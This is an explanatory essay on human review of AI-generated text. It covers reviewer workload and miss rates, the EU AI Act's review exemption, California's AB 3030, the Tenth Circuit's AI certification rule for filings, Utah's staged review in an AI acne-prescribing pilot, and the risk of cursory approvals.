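Primary care doctors typically spend 1.5 hours a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is 36 seconds per message, including any reply. At that pace, a doctor would get through about 267 messages in the time it takes to check the 40-claim article. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day, or less than five minutes each in an eight-hour day. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians took over 11 minutes per document and still missed about half of the omissions when working without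 flags.

This kind of review suits a help article better than a single message, because the shop checks the article once and uses it many times. If the shop uses the article to answer 1,000 customers before it expires, 160 minutes of review comes to less than ten seconds per customer.

The reviewer can also start with the claims most likely to cause harm. In the cardiology audit, 42.4% of the confirmed hallucinations involved a numerical threshold, and another 23.7% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. If ten of the article's 40 claims contain a number, a deadline, a condition or an exception, checking those ten takes 40 minutes.

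## Laws and court rules that depend on human review

Reviewers miss many errors, but some laws and court rules treat a text differently once a person has reviewed it. In the European Union and California, an organisation can leave out a notice that AI wrote a text if a person has reviewed it. From January 2027, a US appeals court will require a certificate that a person has checked any filing prepared with AI. Google gives website publishers similar advice, though it has no legal force.

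| Rule | Who reviews | What | When | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Someone with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | Published text on matters of public interest | Before publication | A named holder of editorial responsibility and, for most signatories of a voluntary code, a review policy | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider | Messages about a patient's health | Before sending, by implication | None specified | Fines, or action against a licence |
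| Tenth Circuit rule | A person, for the lawyer or self-represented party | Authorities, quotations and citations | Before filing | A certificate | Anything from a fine to losing the appeal |
| Google's advice | Not specified | All AI-generated content | Before publication | None | No fine |

### Review in place of a label in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform the public "on matters of public interest". Disclosure is not required if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

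The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these words, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, so the shop's chatbot replies to individual customers fall outside the rule. Ordinary product descriptions also fall outside it, and the refund article probably does. A model-written page on avoiding burns from the coffee machine might be covered, because consumer safety is a matter of public interest.

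Human review means "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people who know the subject, and must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its sources are trustworthy. This standard is broader than a groundedness check, which assumes the source is reliable.

A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't qualify as human review. In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles and a human editor then corrects only the grammar, so the articles still need a label. The shop therefore couldn't count its checker as the reviewer.

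The exception no longer applies if a model makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The shop's gate is stricter, because any edit cancels the approval. This part of the guidelines mentions only AI edits, so a label apparently still wouldn't be required if an employee changed "30 days" to "60 days" after sign-off. That makes sense for a rule about disclosing AI, but the customer could still be given the wrong deadline.

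The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) covers what records to keep. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. They must also publish contact details for that person, role or company, but they don't have to "document individual instances of human review".

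According to the guidelines, having an editorial policy doesn't prove that review took place, but a signatory may have no other record. If an authority questions an article, the publisher might be unable to show that anyone read it. Logging every review would be a burden for a small publisher, but the shop could do it easily because its gate already records who approved which version.

The code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. Those that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply.

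National authorities do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. If the shop had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum would be €60,000. The fine is for failing to disclose AI text, so a properly reviewed article with a serious mistake doesn't breach Article 50(4), and neither does an unreviewed article that carries the label.

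Google's advice covers more text, but Google has less power to enforce it. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* on 1 October 2026 that the company now tells publishers to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it. Google's reason is that models predict likely words and may therefore get facts wrong. The instruction applies to refund pages as well as news stories, but it doesn't specify who should do the checking or require a record of it. Google can't fine publishers, but it decides where their pages appear in its search results.

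### "Read and reviewed" in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The disclosure goes at the top of a letter or email and stays on screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

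A message needs neither the disclosure nor the contact instructions if it was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law defines "health care provider" but not "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the provider to open the patient's record, know the relevant specialty or document the review. The EU guidelines, by contrast, require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and check the facts.

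Most doctors in the simulated exercise missed the error in the draft that described a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Under AB 3030, a doctor who read such a draft and sent it unchanged could leave out the notice. The parent would then have less reason to question the dangerous advice and no instructions for reaching someone else.

There is still a case for the exemption. Patients would learn little from the notice if it appeared on every message, including those a doctor had carefully rewritten. Without the exemption, offices would also have no legal incentive to have a provider read the drafts, though a quick glance may be enough to qualify for it.

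ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains that facilities and clinics face fines and action against their licences, while doctors face professional discipline. As in the EU, the violation is failing to give the notice. Other laws, such as malpractice law, cover harm from bad advice.

### A certificate for court filings

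The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has adopted the rule it proposed in September 2026. The court published its new rules on 20 November, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*.

РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, describes the Tenth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI use in court filings. Lawyers and people who represent themselves may still use AI but must certify that a person checked the document before filing. The person must confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the rulings support the arguments.

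The last of these checks should catch a real case cited for something it doesn't support, but it might not catch an outdated rule like the one in Lexis+ AI's abortion answer. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that the September proposal also required a person to check the legal analysis. A careful check should include whether the law is current.

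The Tenth Circuit could already punish unchecked filings. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it ruled against a woman who was representing herself and gave her misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for dismissing the appeal. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that the court fined a lawyer $1,000 after she cited seven nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. She had "mistakenly assumed" that the output was accurate and hadn't compared the quotations with the actual rulings.

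The Fifth Circuit considered a similar certificate but dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. According to InternetUA, the Tenth Circuit's clerk agrees that lawyers already had to check their filings but says the court keeps receiving AI-assisted documents that nobody has checked properly.

The certificate makes it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance, because signing it without opening the cases is a false statement to the court, even if she believed the citations were real. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the court may treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal, impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees. The penalty can fall on the lawyer who signed, the client or both.

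It will be hard to tell whether the rule reduces errors. Charlotin, who keeps the database of such cases, told the ABA Journal that cases with invented citations have decreased this year because people are more aware of the problem and models have improved. However, his database's total has roughly tripled since late 2025. If invented citations are already becoming rarer, a drop in the Tenth Circuit in 2027 might have happened without the certificate. Comparing the circuit with other appeals courts would be more informative.

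The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires AI-written text to have been "verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". A doctor in California can read and review a message and still miss an error, but it is harder to argue that someone verified a fictitious case "as accurate". According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, state judges in Connecticut also require checks of evidence produced by AI, and a violation can end the case.

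The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re* (2025) order on AI contrasts chatbots with "traditional legal databases curated by human beings". That distinction is less useful now that Westlaw and Lexis have their own AI tools.

### Utah's graded review

Utah's AI prescribing pilot reduces human review as the number of patients grows. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

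| Patients | What a doctor does | Can review stop a wrong prescription before it is issued? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards | No |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No |

In the first stage, the doctor's approval is a record that somebody reviewed the prescription, though it doesn't show how carefully. The state approved the pilot, so it could presumably end the pilot if the reviews went badly.

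The first stage also gives an early estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but 100 patients is a small sample. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 was:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean record would therefore be good evidence only that the error rate was below about 3%, assuming the doctor noticed every error. If she caught only 35% of errors, as in the study of patient messages, the true rate could be as high as about 8.5%.

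Later reviews can't protect the patient whose prescription was wrong, but they can prevent the same mistake from affecting others. Suppose the weekly sample contains 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. Even a perfect reviewer would find an error in only about 18% of weeks, so finding the first one would take five or six weeks on average. That delay may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for insulin.

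The shop could review its chatbot's answers the same way. An employee would approve the first 100 before customers saw them, then read later ones after they had gone out. The shop should also set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage, since reaching 100 answers doesn't show that they were good. A new model or a change in refund policy should restart the count, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

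### Fixing responsibility and finding errors

Human review can catch mistakes before they cause harm and make someone answerable for the text. The EU, California and Tenth Circuit rules do more to assign responsibility than to catch mistakes. Each identifies someone who can face a penalty, but none requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Making someone responsible for published content is useful even when the reviewer misses an error. A reader who finds a false statement in an article knows whom to contact, and someone has a duty to deal with the complaint. The prospect of a penalty also gives people a reason to check properly or use AI less. Clear responsibility also keeps the people involved from blaming one another. In *Farris*, for example, the lawyer couldn't blame his staff or CoCounsel.

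The main objection is that these rules encourage organisations to approve content without properly checking it. In the EU and California, an organisation that reviews its content can drop a notice it may not want readers to see. Checking every fact in an article could take an hour, while clicking "approve" takes a second, and outsiders can't easily tell which the reviewer did. The EU guidelines exclude cursory approval, but without a record of each review, an authority would have trouble proving that a review was cursory. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell an automatic checker, argue that a safeguard "that depends on a tired person remembering to check does not scale". The research on reviewers gives that view some support.

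The Tenth Circuit's rule is less open to this objection. A lawyer who signs the certificate still has all her other duties, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up her citations, while a patient has no comparable way to check a doctor's message.

A small fine may still not be enough. Suppose it costs $600 of a lawyer's time to check a brief. Without the check, there is a 10% chance that the brief contains an invented case, and an 80% chance that the court would notice it. If checking would reliably find the case, it pays for itself only when the penalty is at least

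$600 / (0.10 × 0.80) = $7,500

A $1,000 fine is well below that. The loss of an appeal, professional discipline or damage to the lawyer's reputation could easily exceed it.

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had no real chance to find the error. A doctor with a full inbox can't investigate every message, and the clinic may have set that workload. Someone who represents herself in court may lack access to a legal database. The EU rule partly addresses this by letting the publishing company hold editorial responsibility, giving it a reason to allow enough time for review. AB 3030 likewise requires the facility or office to include the notice.

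Lawmakers could make it harder to approve text without properly checking it by requiring evidence that a reviewer couldn't produce after a quick glance. One model is Wiki Education's practice of asking for the passage that supports each claim. Regulators could also recheck a random sample of approved texts, much as Utah's doctors check a sample of prescriptions, and publish how many errors the reviewers missed.
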